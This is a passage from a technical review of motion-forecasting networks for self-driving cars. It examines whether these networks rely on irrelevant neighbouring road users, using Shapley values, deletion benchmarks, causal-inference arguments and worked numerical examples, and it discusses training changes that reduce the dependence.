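| Car ahead first | 0.80 − 1.20 = −0.40 | 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10 |
| Parked car first | 0.90 − 1.10 = −0.20 | 1.10 − 1.20 = −0.10 |
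| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.30** | **0.00** |

The parked car has a Shapley value of zero even though it affects the model's predictions. On its own, it improves the prediction a little, perhaps because it indicates that the street is slow. When the input already includes the car ahead, adding the parked car makes the prediction worse, and the two effects cancel in the average.

The agents' values always add up to the difference between the error with all of them present and the error with none, here −0.30 metres. An agent that never changes the error gets a value of zero. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) lists these among the four properties that only Shapley's formula satisfies together.

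The exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of agents, which for 24 agents means nearly 17 million runs per scene, so Jost and colleagues approximate it by adding the agents in a random sample of orders. They mostly measure error by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high when a model gives the true path a low probability. Unlike minADE, NLL accounts for the probabilities of all the predicted paths.

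The formula does not specify how to run a model without an agent. In image recognition, researchers often replace the missing part with an average value or a random sample, but an "average" car would still be a car in the scene. Makansi and colleagues wanted the model to behave as if the agent had never been there. The models they studied represent a scene as a graph, in which an edge carries information from each neighbour to the target, so Makansi and colleagues removed an agent by cutting its edge. As a check, they also replaced basketball players with random players from other games, which made only a minor difference.

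### Neighbours that made no difference

Makansi and colleagues tested two leading models from 2020, Trajectron++ and PECNet, and their own strengthened version of Trajectron++, called Trajectron++Edge. Trajectron++ merges information from all neighbours of the same type before passing it to the target, while Trajectron++Edge has a separate edge for each neighbour.

In each scene, Makansi and colleagues took the contribution of the neighbour that helped the prediction most, and averaged these contributions over all scenes. This should exaggerate the role of neighbours, because the best of ten meaningless contributions will usually be slightly positive. The average was still close to zero on three standard datasets: the ETH-UCY walking scenes, the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) and nuScenes, which contains driving in Boston and Singapore. They then inserted an agent taken from another scene or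 another moment, and it contributed almost exactly as much as the real neighbours did.

The results differed for SportVU, a dataset of professional basketball games. The next table gives minADE with all neighbours and after cutting the edges to all of them.

| Model | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
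| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

On the basketball data, removing the edges between agents raised the error of Trajectron++ by 36% and that of the strengthened version, Trajectron++Edge, by 57%. Both models could therefore learn from other agents when doing so improved their predictions. On nuScenes, Trajectron++Edge had about half the error of the original, and it kept all of this advantage when the neighbours were removed. The improvement must have come from something other than how it handles interactions, probably its deeper network for the target's own past.

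Makansi and colleagues also retrained Trajectron++ from scratch on ETH-UCY without neighbours. The average error was 0.30 metres with or without neighbours, and in one of the five scenes it was slightly lower without them (0.58 metres against 0.61). This is stronger evidence than removing edges from a trained model, because the retrained network could adapt to the absence of neighbours during training.

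They suggest that pedestrians in ETH-UCY mostly walk straight to their destinations and interact only to avoid collisions, while basketball players interact throughout the game. An earlier pedestrian study, *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), fits this explanation because its networks predicted no better even when given the neighbours' true future paths.

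Some models may also ignore neighbours because of how they learn. *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2021) studies networks that compress the true future path into a short code during training and then reconstruct the path from it. Since the code already contains the answer, the network can do well in training without learning how agents affect one another. Tang and colleagues used attention that can set weights to exactly zero, so they could count the neighbours that the network ignored. On the Argoverse driving dataset, two standard versions gave nonzero weight to only 1.3% and 0.4% of neighbours. Adding a second training task, in which the network had to predict without the code, raised the share to 28.5%. It also reduced the error of a single predicted path to 1.59 metres, compared with 1.73 metres for the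 better standard version.

In that case the neighbours did carry useful information that the standard networks failed to use. Trajectron++ belongs to the same family of models, but its latent code can hold much less information. Tang and colleagues think this could make the problem milder, but they did not test it.

### Neighbours that help and neighbours that hurt

Jost and colleagues calculated Shapley values for five newer models. They call an agent with a negative value, meaning it reduces the error, a "Super Agent", and one that increases the error a "Confounding Agent". The names describe whether an agent helps or hurts a given model's prediction in a given scene, not causal relationships.

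They then ran an insertion test, a method first used in image recognition. They started with none of the surrounding agents and added them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error falls until all the helpful agents are present, then rises as the harmful ones are added. The table gives the error at the start, minimum and end of this U-shaped curve. The last column shows how much of the reduction from the helpful agents is lost when the harmful ones are added.

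| Model | Dataset | minADE, no other agents (m) | minADE, helpful agents only (m) | minADE, all agents (m) | Reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| MTR | WOMD | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |
| EDA | WOMD | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |
| BeTop | WOMD | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |

The errors on the two datasets cover different periods, so the percentages are easier to compare. For QEANet, the helpful agents reduce the error by 0.155 metres but the harmful ones add back 0.092, so all the surrounding agents together reduce it by only 0.063 metres, or about 6%.

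Jost and colleagues write that the helpful and harmful contributions "nearly cancel out". This is fair for the nuScenes models when measured by NLL, where QEANet loses 67% of the reduction in NLL and LAformer loses 75%. It does not fit MTR or EDA, where removing the harmful agents improves minADE by about half a centimetre, while removing all surrounding agents raises it by 25% or more.

Datasets alone do not explain the difference, because BeTop was also trained on WOMD and still lost a quarter of the reduction. BeTop predicts two interacting vehicles jointly, and Jost and colleagues tested it on scenes that Waymo had selected for interaction. For MTR and EDA, they used only scenes with at most 24 agents to save computing time, but nearly half of WOMD's scenes contain more than 32. The results for MTR and EDA, which look best, therefore leave out the crowded streets where irrelevant agents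 are most numerous.

### Choosing the helpful agents with hindsight

Jost and colleagues identify which agents help by comparing the predictions with the path the target actually took. They point out that a car on the road could not use this method to choose which agents to ignore, because it would need to know that path in advance. Keeping only the helpful agents would also reduce the error even if no agent carried any information, because the agents are selected using the true path.

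Suppose a target has 20 neighbours, and each one shifts the error by 2 centimetres, up or down at random. In a typical scene, about ten shifts go up and ten go down, so together they barely change the error. If someone then uses the true path to select only the ten neighbours that lowered the error, it falls by 20 centimetres. Adding the other ten brings it back up. Chance alone can therefore produce the same U-shaped curve, with a dip about twice as deep as the 9-centimetre gap between QEANet's minimum error and its error with all agents.

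The U shape therefore shows that the model's predictions change in response to many surrounding agents, not that some agents are reliably useful and others reliably misleading. If the model ignored the irrelevant agents, they would have no effects to select from. This suggests that QEANet reacts to many agents it should ignore, and that MTR reacts to far fewer, at least in uncrowded scenes.

Comparing QEANet's performance on training and validation scenes helps to separate chance from learning. The harmful agents had a much stronger effect on the validation scenes, although they were selected in hindsight in the same way for both. Jost and colleagues take this as a hint of overfitting. During training, the network can learn to use an irrelevant car as a marker for a particular scene, and reacting to that car improves its prediction. In a new scene, the network reacts similarly to a similar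 car, but the car no longer indicates the right prediction.

A more direct check would be to choose the helpful agents with one trained network and test a second network on the same agents. If those agents help because of what they are doing on the road, the second network should show most of the same improvement. Jost and colleagues report no such test, but they did measure how often separately trained networks agree.

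### Disagreement between training runs

Jost and colleagues trained five QEANets from different random starting points and counted how many of them each agent helped. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of helping each network, the result would be the same for all five networks for about one agent in 16. The actual counts closely followed this random baseline.

QEANet's predictions involve some chance, so Jost and colleagues also ran one trained network five times. Most agents either helped the prediction in every run or hurt it in every run. Randomness within a single network therefore does not explain why the effects of surrounding agents differ so much between trained networks.

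Whether a cyclist caused a driver to slow down does not depend on the random numbers used to start training a network. If the cyclist affects the predictions of five equally accurate networks differently, they cannot all be responding to the cyclist correctly.

The same kind of disagreement occurs outside driving. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks at a time on tasks such as recognising spoken letters and small images. Networks with similar accuracy could rely on different features even when they gave the same answer. The researchers caution that different attributions do not prove that the networks work by different causal mechanisms. For example, two cars in a convoy give almost the same information about the speed of traffic, so one network might rely on the front car and another on the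 rear car, and both would make the same prediction.

Counting agents as helpful or harmful also gives an agent that shifts the error by a millimetre the same weight as one that shifts it by a metre. If five networks all responded correctly to the five agents that matter in a scene, but also reacted very slightly and at random to the 35 that don't, they would agree on every important agent. Yet the results for seven out of eight agents would look random. The near-random pattern could therefore occur even if the networks agree on what matters most. Giving more weight to agents with large effects would make the comparison more informative.

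### Comparing attributions with human labels

Jost and colleagues used the CausalAgents labels to examine the important agents separately, comparing the labels with Shapley values from five trained copies of MTR. Agents that people had labelled as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction, and many made it worse. For non-causal agents, the results again followed the random baseline. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model does not prioritize the agents that matter.

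That conclusion is too strong, because we would expect the same result for non-causal agents from a good model as from a bad one. When an effect is tiny and random, its sign is random too. And when the same study deleted whole groups of agents, removing the causal agents changed MTR's error nearly five times as much as removing the non-causal ones. MTR evidently responds much more strongly to causal agents, even if its response does not always improve the prediction.

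Including a causal agent can make a prediction worse even when the model is correct. Suppose that when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, drivers keep their speed 60% of the time and slow down 40% of the time. A model with the pedestrian in its input predicts exactly these probabilities. Without the pedestrian, it gives a 95% probability to keeping speed, so if the driver does keep speed, the model gives the actual outcome a higher probability without the pedestrian than with it.

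| What the driver does | How often | NLL without the pedestrian | NLL with the pedestrian | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | 60% | 0.05 | 0.51 | +0.46 |
| Slows down | 40% | 3.00 | 0.92 | −2.08 |

The pedestrian lowers the average NLL by 0.56, so the model is right to take the pedestrian into account. But in the 60% of scenes where the driver keeps going, the pedestrian counts as harmful. Many slightly harmful agents beside a few very helpful ones can therefore result from sensible caution. Makansi and colleagues had earlier found a similar case in basketball. During a counter-attack, a player running in the opposite direction to the target made the prediction of the target's path worse, though he was clearly part of the same play.

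However, the pedestrian example does not explain disagreement between training runs, because the pedestrian would worsen the predictions of five good models in the same scenes. It also does not explain why some non-causal agents have such large effects. Non-causal agents that hurt the prediction in all five copies of MTR raised the NLL by more than 4 on average, while causal agents that helped in all five lowered it by only about 0.5. Choosing agents by the direction of their effect inflates both averages, but an increase of 4 is too large to be trivial, and it is the best evidence in the attribution results that some non-causal agents seriously mislead the model.

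### Why a contribution to accuracy is not a causal influence

Shapley values measure how much an agent improves a prediction, and an agent can do this without affecting the target. Makansi and colleagues discuss the gap between the two through Granger causality, a test for data recorded over time. As Ahmadi and colleagues define it, $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$ if the past of $X$ provides significant information about the future of $Y$ beyond what the past of $Y$ already contains. In the stricter form that Makansi and colleagues use, the comparison also includes the past of everything else that the researcher has observed. An improvement in prediction then indicates a real causal influence if three conditions hold:

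1. Every influence takes some time to act.
2. No unobserved factor affects two or more of the observed variables.
3. The prediction makes the best possible use of the available information.

Traffic roughly meets the first condition, since drivers take longer to react than the tenth of a second between recorded positions. It often violates the second. For example, two drivers approaching a green light in neighbouring lanes may both see a pedestrian countdown that is about to reach zero, which the dataset does not record. If one driver starts to brake slightly earlier, that car's braking helps to predict the other's, although neither driver is reacting to the other.

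Using an agent's future instead of its past does not remove this problem. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo gave a model one vehicle's future path and had it predict another's. This reduced the average error, weighted by the probability of each predicted path, by 10% across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles. Vehicles therefore do carry information about one another, unlike the pedestrians in the 2019 study. But knowing the future path of one of the two cars at the light would also improve the prediction for the other. The paper's measure of interaction is also symmetric, so it gives the same score for a car's influence on the car behind it as for that car's influence on the one in front.

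The third condition concerns the model, which may have failed to learn an influence that exists. Makansi and colleagues therefore do not take a Shapley value near zero as proof that neighbours have no effect. They do think that a helpful contribution suggests a causal influence if the first two conditions hold.

Even that depends on how a researcher removes an agent. Ma and Tourani constructed an example in which three independent causes, $A$, $B$ and $C$, contribute equally to a target $T$ and also contribute to another variable, $S$. In traffic, $T$ could be the speed of the target vehicle, $S$ the speed of a car in the next lane, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ three road conditions that affect both. The car in the next lane has no effect on the target vehicle. When contributions are measured by the share of the variation in $T$ that a model explains, each real cause gets a Shapley value of 0.165,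 but $S$ gets 0.255.

$S$ has a high Shapley value because it summarises all three causes, which makes it useful whenever any of them is missing. Adding $S$ to a model that already has $A$, $B$ and $C$ leaves the explained share at 75%. The strict Granger comparison would therefore correctly give $S$ no credit here, unlike the Shapley value.

Ma and Tourani's calculation uses the best possible model for each combination of variables, whereas Makansi and colleagues cut edges in a single trained model. If that model had learned the true relationship, it would give $S$ no weight, and cutting $S$'s edge would not change the prediction. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) also points out that Shapley values can credit unimportant features when the method fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Cutting edges avoids this error only if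 the model relies on the right agents, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

### Are neighbours ignored or used inconsistently?

Jost and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Makansi and colleagues. They argue that the inconsistent influence of neighbours limits performance, rather than a failure of models to pay attention to them. The main score used by Makansi and colleagues took the most helpful neighbour in each scene and was still close to zero. This makes it unlikely that the earlier models had the same inconsistency, hidden because helpful and harmful neighbours cancelled out when all were removed.

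The simplest explanation is that the models changed. On nuScenes, which both groups used, removing all neighbours did not change Trajectron++'s error but raised QEANet's by 6% and LAformer's by 8%. Newer networks get more useful information from other agents, but those agents can now also make their predictions worse.

It is less certain how much neighbouring agents improve the newer models' predictions. MTR's error is 22% lower with all agents than with none, but part of that gap probably arises because an empty street is unlike most of its training data. Makansi and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining Trajectron++ without neighbours, but Jost and colleagues report no such retraining for MTR. For comparison, adding interactions to Ettinger and colleagues' simple baseline, which already used the map, reduced its error by 12%.

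## Why models come to depend on irrelevant agents

Training rewards a forecasting network for using any input that helps predict the recorded paths, whether or not that input affects the target's motion. Many road users that don't affect the target are still evidence of something that does, such as a red light, so even an ideal network would use some of them. Part of the sensitivity in the deletion tests therefore reflects reasonable inference. Roelofs and colleagues offered four explanations for the rest, with evidence ranging from a controlled experiment to a single hand-picked scene.

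### Two cars at a red light

Suppose a target and another car approach a junction in neighbouring lanes, and the dataset does not contain the state of the traffic light. In 100 such approaches, the light is red 50 times and green 50 times. Over the next eight seconds, the target covers 40 metres if it stops at a red light, or 100 metres if it drives through a green one. The other car is slightly ahead, so its driver reacts first. In 45 of the 50 red approaches, it brakes within the one second of history that the model receives. It also does so in 5 of the 50 green approaches, perhaps to turn into a driveway.

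A model that does not use the other car cannot distinguish a red light from a green one. If training minimises the squared error of a single prediction, the model will predict the average distance, 70 metres, and be wrong by 30 metres every time. A model that uses the other car predicts 46 metres when that car brakes ($0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 100$) and 94 metres when it does not.

| Light | Other car | Approaches | Target's distance (m) | Prediction using the other car (m) | Error (m) | Error ignoring the other car (m) |
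|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brakes | 45 | 40 | 46 | 6 | 30 |
| Red | Does not brake | 5 | 40 | 94 | 54 | 30 |
| Green | Brakes | 5 | 100 | 46 | 54 | 30 |
| Green | Does not brake | 45 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 30 |
| **Average** | | | | | **10.8** | **30** |

Using the other car cuts the average error by almost two thirds, so training will favour it. The advantage also appears in held-out recordings, because the drivers in them stop for red lights too.

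If the other car is deleted, the target still stops for the light, so a labeller would rightly call the other car non-causal. But the deletion removes the model's only evidence about the light, so the best available prediction is 70 metres again. The error rises from 6 to 30 metres in 90 approaches and falls from 54 to 30 metres in the other 10. The absolute change is 24 metres every time, or a relative sensitivity of 222%, even though the model made the best possible prediction both before and after the deletion.

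Real forecasters return six paths, which reduces the effect considerably. If one path stops at the line and another drives through, both before and after the deletion, the probabilities change but minADE barely does. Reasonable inference of this kind should therefore affect scores that use probabilities, such as mAP, more than Abs(Δ).

### Predictive and causal information

When two cars brake for the same red light, the other car's braking helps predict that the target will slow but does not cause it to. If the other driver were forced to brake on a green light, the target would not slow. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* gives another example, the density of agents, which often correlates with how sharply a path bends because the surroundings influence both.

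When the input contains the true cause, accurately measured, the correlate should add nothing. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed this for a linear model, which they used to think about text classifiers. Applied loosely to the junction, let $z$ be the setting of the signal controller, $x_1$ the light facing the target, $x_2$ the other car's speed and $y$ the target's speed:

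$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y .$$

The $u$ terms are independent random variation, and here $z$ and all of them have variance 1. A regression of $y$ on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the light a weight of 1 and the other car a weight of 0. If the dataset instead contains the light with a measurement error of variance $s^2$, the weights become

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s^2}{3 + 2s^2} .$$

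With $s^2 = 1$, the light's weight is 0.6 and the other car's is 0.2. As the error grows, the light's weight falls towards zero and the other car's rises towards one half. This example is a linear regression, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a deep network learns from limited data act much like measurement error. A forecasting network may therefore rely on the other car even when the light is in the input.

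*Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7% of the traffic signal states in WOMD are missing or unknown, mainly because the AV's cameras capture only the lights for its own approach. Some of the recorded states are also wrong. The original data imply that 15.7% of vehicles ran red lights, and the paper's corrections lowered this figure to 2.9%.

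They filled the gaps largely from the movements of vehicles. For example, a car that nears the stop line at speed without slowing probably has a green light. In a simulated junction where they knew the true states, the method identified 96–98% of them correctly. It also used the remaining signal data, the standard rules of signal timing and one second of future movement, which a forecaster does not have. Still, other cars are clearly good evidence about a light. However, this justifies less of the sensitivity in the deletion tests than it might seem to, because the model in those tests predicts the motion of the AV, and the cameras usually see the AV's own light.

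Roboticists sometimes make this kind of inference on purpose. *People as Sensors* (2017) uses a driver's behaviour to infer what the robot's sensors cannot detect, such as a hidden pedestrian. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) makes the same kind of inference by combining evidence from several drivers.

Relying on a correlate becomes a fault when the model gives it more weight than the evidence deserves. For example, a model might predict that the target will stop because vehicles in the next lane are waiting at a red arrow, even though its input clearly shows a green light for the target. Or, after the deletion in the example, it might predict 100 metres instead of 70, as if an empty lane meant a green light. A prediction that no driver could follow is a fault whatever the model inferred. The deletion test does not separate any of these faults from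 the reasonable change from 46 to 70 metres.

A recent method for auditing driving planners has the same difficulty. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) looks for inputs that a planner relies on heavily but a physics-based rule classifies as irrelevant, and calls each one "by construction a spurious dependency". The audit should catch the paper's example of a planner that slows near a particular building because drivers in the recordings often slowed there, but it would probably also flag the car at the red light.

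### Evidence that training picks up such correlations

*Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* tested this by adding a non-causal input to the ETH-UCY pedestrian data. The input was a number that imitated the sensor's noise level but depended on how much the pedestrian's velocity was about to change. A multiplier scaled this number and was set to 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the four training locations. In the fifth location, a standard network predicted well while the multiplier stayed within that range, but at 64 its average error roughly tripled to 3.0 metres. In one example, the predicted path became much shorter even though the pedestrian's movements were the same.

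This is a controlled experiment, because only the planted input changed. However, a multiplier of 64 also produces numbers far larger than any in training, so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar values. Another network, whose training penalised correlations that differed between locations, stayed much steadier on the same inputs, so large values alone do not make the failure inevitable.

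An experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues suggests that using irrelevant agents makes predictions slightly more accurate in real traffic. When they restricted their model's attention to agents that a separate component judged to be causal, its relative sensitivity fell from 23.6% to 15.4%, but its prediction error (minADE) on the unchanged scenes rose from 0.385 to 0.395 metres. They attribute the unrestricted model's slight advantage to overfitting to spurious features, but overfitting normally worsens predictions on held-out scenes, which is where the advantage appeared. A correlation that holds throughout the dataset seems a better explanation. The component also misjudges many agents, so some of the lost accuracy may come from ignoring agents that did matter.

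*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports the same trade-off outside driving. A model that could use any correlation had lower error than a more restricted model on familiar data, but higher error once the correlations between inputs changed.

### Four explanations for the remaining sensitivity

| Explanation | Evidence from Roelofs and colleagues | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
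| Overfitting | Sensitivity falls with more training data | Experiment |
| Overfitting | A prediction gets worse after much longer training | One selected example |
| Unfamiliar, emptied scenes | Sensitivity rises with the share of agents deleted | Correlation |
| Agents as a substitute for the map | Some predictions ignore the road layout | Selected examples |
| Manoeuvres that depend on the data | Some predictions miss the manoeuvre the AV made | Selected examples |

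An overfitted network has learned coincidences in its training data. For example, the only three training scenes with exactly 17 cars in a distant parking lot might all include a left turn. Such a pattern disappears in new recordings, unlike the correlation between two cars stopped at the same red light.

Roelofs and colleagues write that overfitted models are more sensitive to deletions, but they show only one scene as evidence. In that scene, MultiPath++ predicted needless slowing after 1 million training steps, while its most probable path at 210,000 steps, when overfitting began, did not slow down. Reporting Abs(Δ) over the whole validation set at both points would have tested the claim.

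One experiment varied the amount of training data, using the version of MultiPath++ that predicts all agents. The results for each smaller size are averages over three random samples.

| Share of training data | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 1.309 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 1.117 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
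| 80% | 0.901 | 0.925 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

With ten times as much data, Abs(Δ) halved, while the ordinary error fell by only about a quarter. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because coincidences become rarer as data accumulate. But most of the reduction in Abs(Δ) had occurred by the time half the data was used, and doubling the data from there lowered it by only another 15%. Stable correlations would explain the dependence that remains, because more data reinforce them.

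The experiment also fits the explanation that models do worse on unfamiliar scenes. If 1% of WOMD's 487,000 training scenes are nearly empty, the full set contains about 4,900 such scenes and a tenth of it contains about 490. A network trained on the full set therefore sees more nearly empty scenes, in addition to having fewer coincidences to learn.

Jost and colleagues' comparison of training and validation scenes points more specifically to overfitting. Harmful agents hurt QEANet's predictions more on validation scenes, and unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference, because removing agents makes both kinds of scene equally unfamiliar. Separately trained networks also disagree about which agents help. This suggests that they learned coincidences, since every network should learn a correlation as strong as the one created by a shared red light. Both results come from the smaller nuScenes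 dataset and may not apply to MultiPath++ on WOMD.

**Unfamiliar, emptied scenes.** Every model was more sensitive in scenes where Roelofs and colleagues deleted a larger share of the agents. This is only a correlation, because the scenes also differ in other ways. For example, a scene where 95% of the agents are irrelevant may be a street lined with parked cars, while one where 60% are irrelevant may be a busy junction.

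Comparing RemoveNoncausal with RemoveNoncausalEqual avoids this problem, because both apply to the same scenes. With 13% of agents causal on average, RemoveNoncausal deletes about 6.7 times as many agents as RemoveNoncausalEqual (87% against 13%), but its Abs(Δ) is only 2.6 times as large (0.131 against 0.051 metres). The combined size of small shifts in unrelated directions grows with the square root of their number, and the square root of 6.7 is also about 2.6. The match is this close partly by luck, since the calculation uses averages over very different scenes. Still, many small dependences on individual agents would be enough to explain the rise, without any special effect of emptying the scene.

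Other road users can reveal some of the same road layout as the map. A line of moving cars marks a lane, and a row of parked cars marks the kerb. In the simple baseline of Ettinger and colleagues, including interactions between agents lowered the error by 0.96 metres without the map but by only 0.18 metres with it, which suggests that about four fifths of their contribution was also available from the map. Training therefore does little to make a network rely on one source rather than the other.

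Predictions like the right turn in the middle of a straight road led Roelofs and colleagues to suspect that their networks use agents in this way, but the paper does not report how often predictions left the road. All three SceneTransformers became slightly more accurate on average when RemoveStatic deleted the parked cars that mark the kerb, which is some evidence against the idea.

*CausalVAD* (2026) describes a related problem in VAD, a network that plans the car's own path. The presence of other agents correlates with the type of road, so the network has difficulty learning the separate effect of each. The planner could then slow down at an empty junction, or react sluggishly to a braking car elsewhere. This could explain why Jeon and colleagues found that driving policies left the road more often when it was empty, but unfamiliar scenes could explain it equally well.

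MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer divide their predicted paths among the possible manoeuvres differently depending on the input. They can use several paths for different speeds of the same manoeuvre, so a plausible manoeuvre may get none. Suppose a network predicts six paths, and a right turn is just likely enough to receive the sixth. If deleting some parked cars makes the network rate the turn as slightly less likely, that path may become another speed for driving straight on. The small change in the network's estimate then raises minADE by several metres.

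This explains the size of the largest failures better than it explains why the network relied on the parked cars. The evidence is again a few selected scenes in which the right manoeuvre disappeared. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same network with a fixed list of manoeuvres and checking whether the changes of more than a metre became rarer.

### Predicting all agents together

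The joint version of SceneTransformer was more sensitive than the marginal version to RemoveNoncausal, which removes non-causal agents from the scene. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that predicting agents jointly makes the network attend more to non-causal ones. If so, the two versions should differ most when those agents are removed.

| Deletion | Marginal, Abs(Δ) (m) | Joint, Abs(Δ) (m) | Joint ÷ marginal |
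|---|---|---|---|
| RemoveCausal | 0.091 | 0.207 | 2.3 |
| RemoveNoncausal | 0.081 | 0.170 | 2.1 |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | 0.025 | 0.051 | 2.0 |
| RemoveStatic | 0.063 | 0.118 | 1.9 |

The joint version is about twice as sensitive to every deletion, and the largest ratio is for causal agents, so it seems to be more sensitive in general rather than to irrelevant agents in particular. The cause could be a shortage of paths for the AV, because the six joint outputs have to cover every other agent's possible manoeuvres as well as the AV's. The two versions share an architecture, so comparing them is a kind of experiment, but it supports the attention hypothesis only weakly.

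### How to separate overfitting from unfamiliarity

Researchers in image recognition had a similar problem when they deleted parts of pictures to find out which parts mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the input with a uniform value. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

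The equivalent in forecasting would be to train and test a new network on scenes with the non-causal agents removed. If its error were higher than the original network's error on full scenes, the removed agents must have carried useful evidence, like the car at the red light. The CausalAgents labels cover only validation data, so someone would have to label training scenes too. The retrained network would also differ from the one whose behaviour needed explaining, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

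Retraining a model on scenes without the irrelevant cars would not show whether the original model's predictions changed because it had overfitted to those cars or because scenes without them were unfamiliar. Retraining removes both causes, since the new model has no irrelevant cars to memorise and is also trained on emptier scenes. Training with random deletions has the same ambiguity.

Swapping the irrelevant agents instead of deleting them would show whether predictions change because the network relies on those particular agents or because deletion leaves the street emptier. Researchers could keep the street equally crowded by replacing each parked car with one from another scene, in a slightly different position, and each distant pedestrian with another distant pedestrian. If emptiness is the problem, predictions should hardly change after a swap, even where deletion changes them a great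 deal. If the network relies on particular agents, swapping them should also change the predictions.

Running the swap on MultiPath++ at 210,000 and 1 million training steps, over all validation scenes, would show whether this reliance grows as the network overfits. The replacements would have to fit the map's layout, since a parked car in the AV's lane would be relevant. Neither Roelofs and colleagues nor Jost and colleagues report such a test.

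## Changes to training and model design that reduce the dependence

Forecasting networks rely less on irrelevant road users when researchers delete road users at random during training, limit which ones a network can attend to, or penalise it for taking in too much information about them. The published methods lower relative sensitivity by 3% to 54% of its original value. But a network can also become less sensitive by responding less to everyone, including the road users that matter. Only Jost and colleagues tested their network for this on recorded traffic.

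### Passing the test by ignoring everyone

A network that ignored all other agents would have a relative sensitivity of 0% under RemoveNoncausal. Ahmadi and colleagues make this point about their own model, in which a single setting controls how many agents the network attends to. On their conference poster, they argue that a robustness score should always be reported with the number of agents attended to.

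Partial indifference is harder to notice. In this invented example, two modified networks both halve the benchmark's main figure:

| Network | Error on unchanged scenes (m) | Sensitivity to non-causal agents | Sensitivity to causal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 20% | 60% |
| Responds half as much to everyone | 0.46 | 10% | 30% |
| Responds half as much to irrelevant agents only | 0.39 | 10% | 60% |

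Only the last network has become more selective, but you can't distinguish it from the network in the row above using the third column alone.

RemoveCausal compares predictions with a path that the AV drove while the causal agents were present, so higher sensitivity to those agents is not always better. But if sensitivity to causal and non-causal agents falls by the same proportion, the network has probably become less responsive in general.

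### Deleting agents during training

The simplest remedy is to delete a few agents from each training scene and leave the target vehicle's recorded path unchanged. A network that relies on a parked car then makes errors whenever that car is missing, so training weakens the dependence. This works only if the deleted agent was irrelevant. If it was a braking car directly ahead of the target vehicle, the network is trained to predict that the target will brake for no visible reason.

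Roelofs and colleagues tried three ways of deleting agents from training scenes. The first deleted any context agent, meaning an agent whose path is not a prediction target in the WOMD challenge. The second deleted only context agents that were standing still. Neither needed human labels. The third used the labels to delete only non-causal agents, so they moved about 30,000 labelled scenes from the validation data into the training set and tested on the rest. They tried deletion probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for the label-free versions. The best was 0.1, which they also used for the labelled version.

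| Network and training | minADE before and after RemoveNoncausal (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++-All, no deletions | 0.900 → 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| MultiPath++-All, any context agent | 0.948 → 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| MultiPath++-All, static context agents | 0.819 → 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |
| MultiPath++ with added scenes, no deletions | 0.395 → 0.408 | 0.150 | 38.0% |
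| MultiPath++ with added scenes, non-causal agents | 0.373 → 0.389 | 0.138 | 37.0% |

Deleting static agents reduced Abs(Δ), measured in metres, by 19% and the ordinary prediction error by 9%. Deleting any context agent reduced Abs(Δ) by only 8% and increased the ordinary error by 5%. It still scored marginally better on relative sensitivity, because a larger ordinary error lowers that measure, which is Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the error. Training the same network on the full dataset instead of half of it had reduced Abs(Δ) by 15%, so deleting static agents achieved slightly more without new recordings.

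Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the static version does better because static agents are less likely to be causal. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If five context agents influence a target and each has a 10% chance of being deleted, at least one of them is missing from 41% of training examples. Many of those examples then train the network to ignore an agent that mattered.

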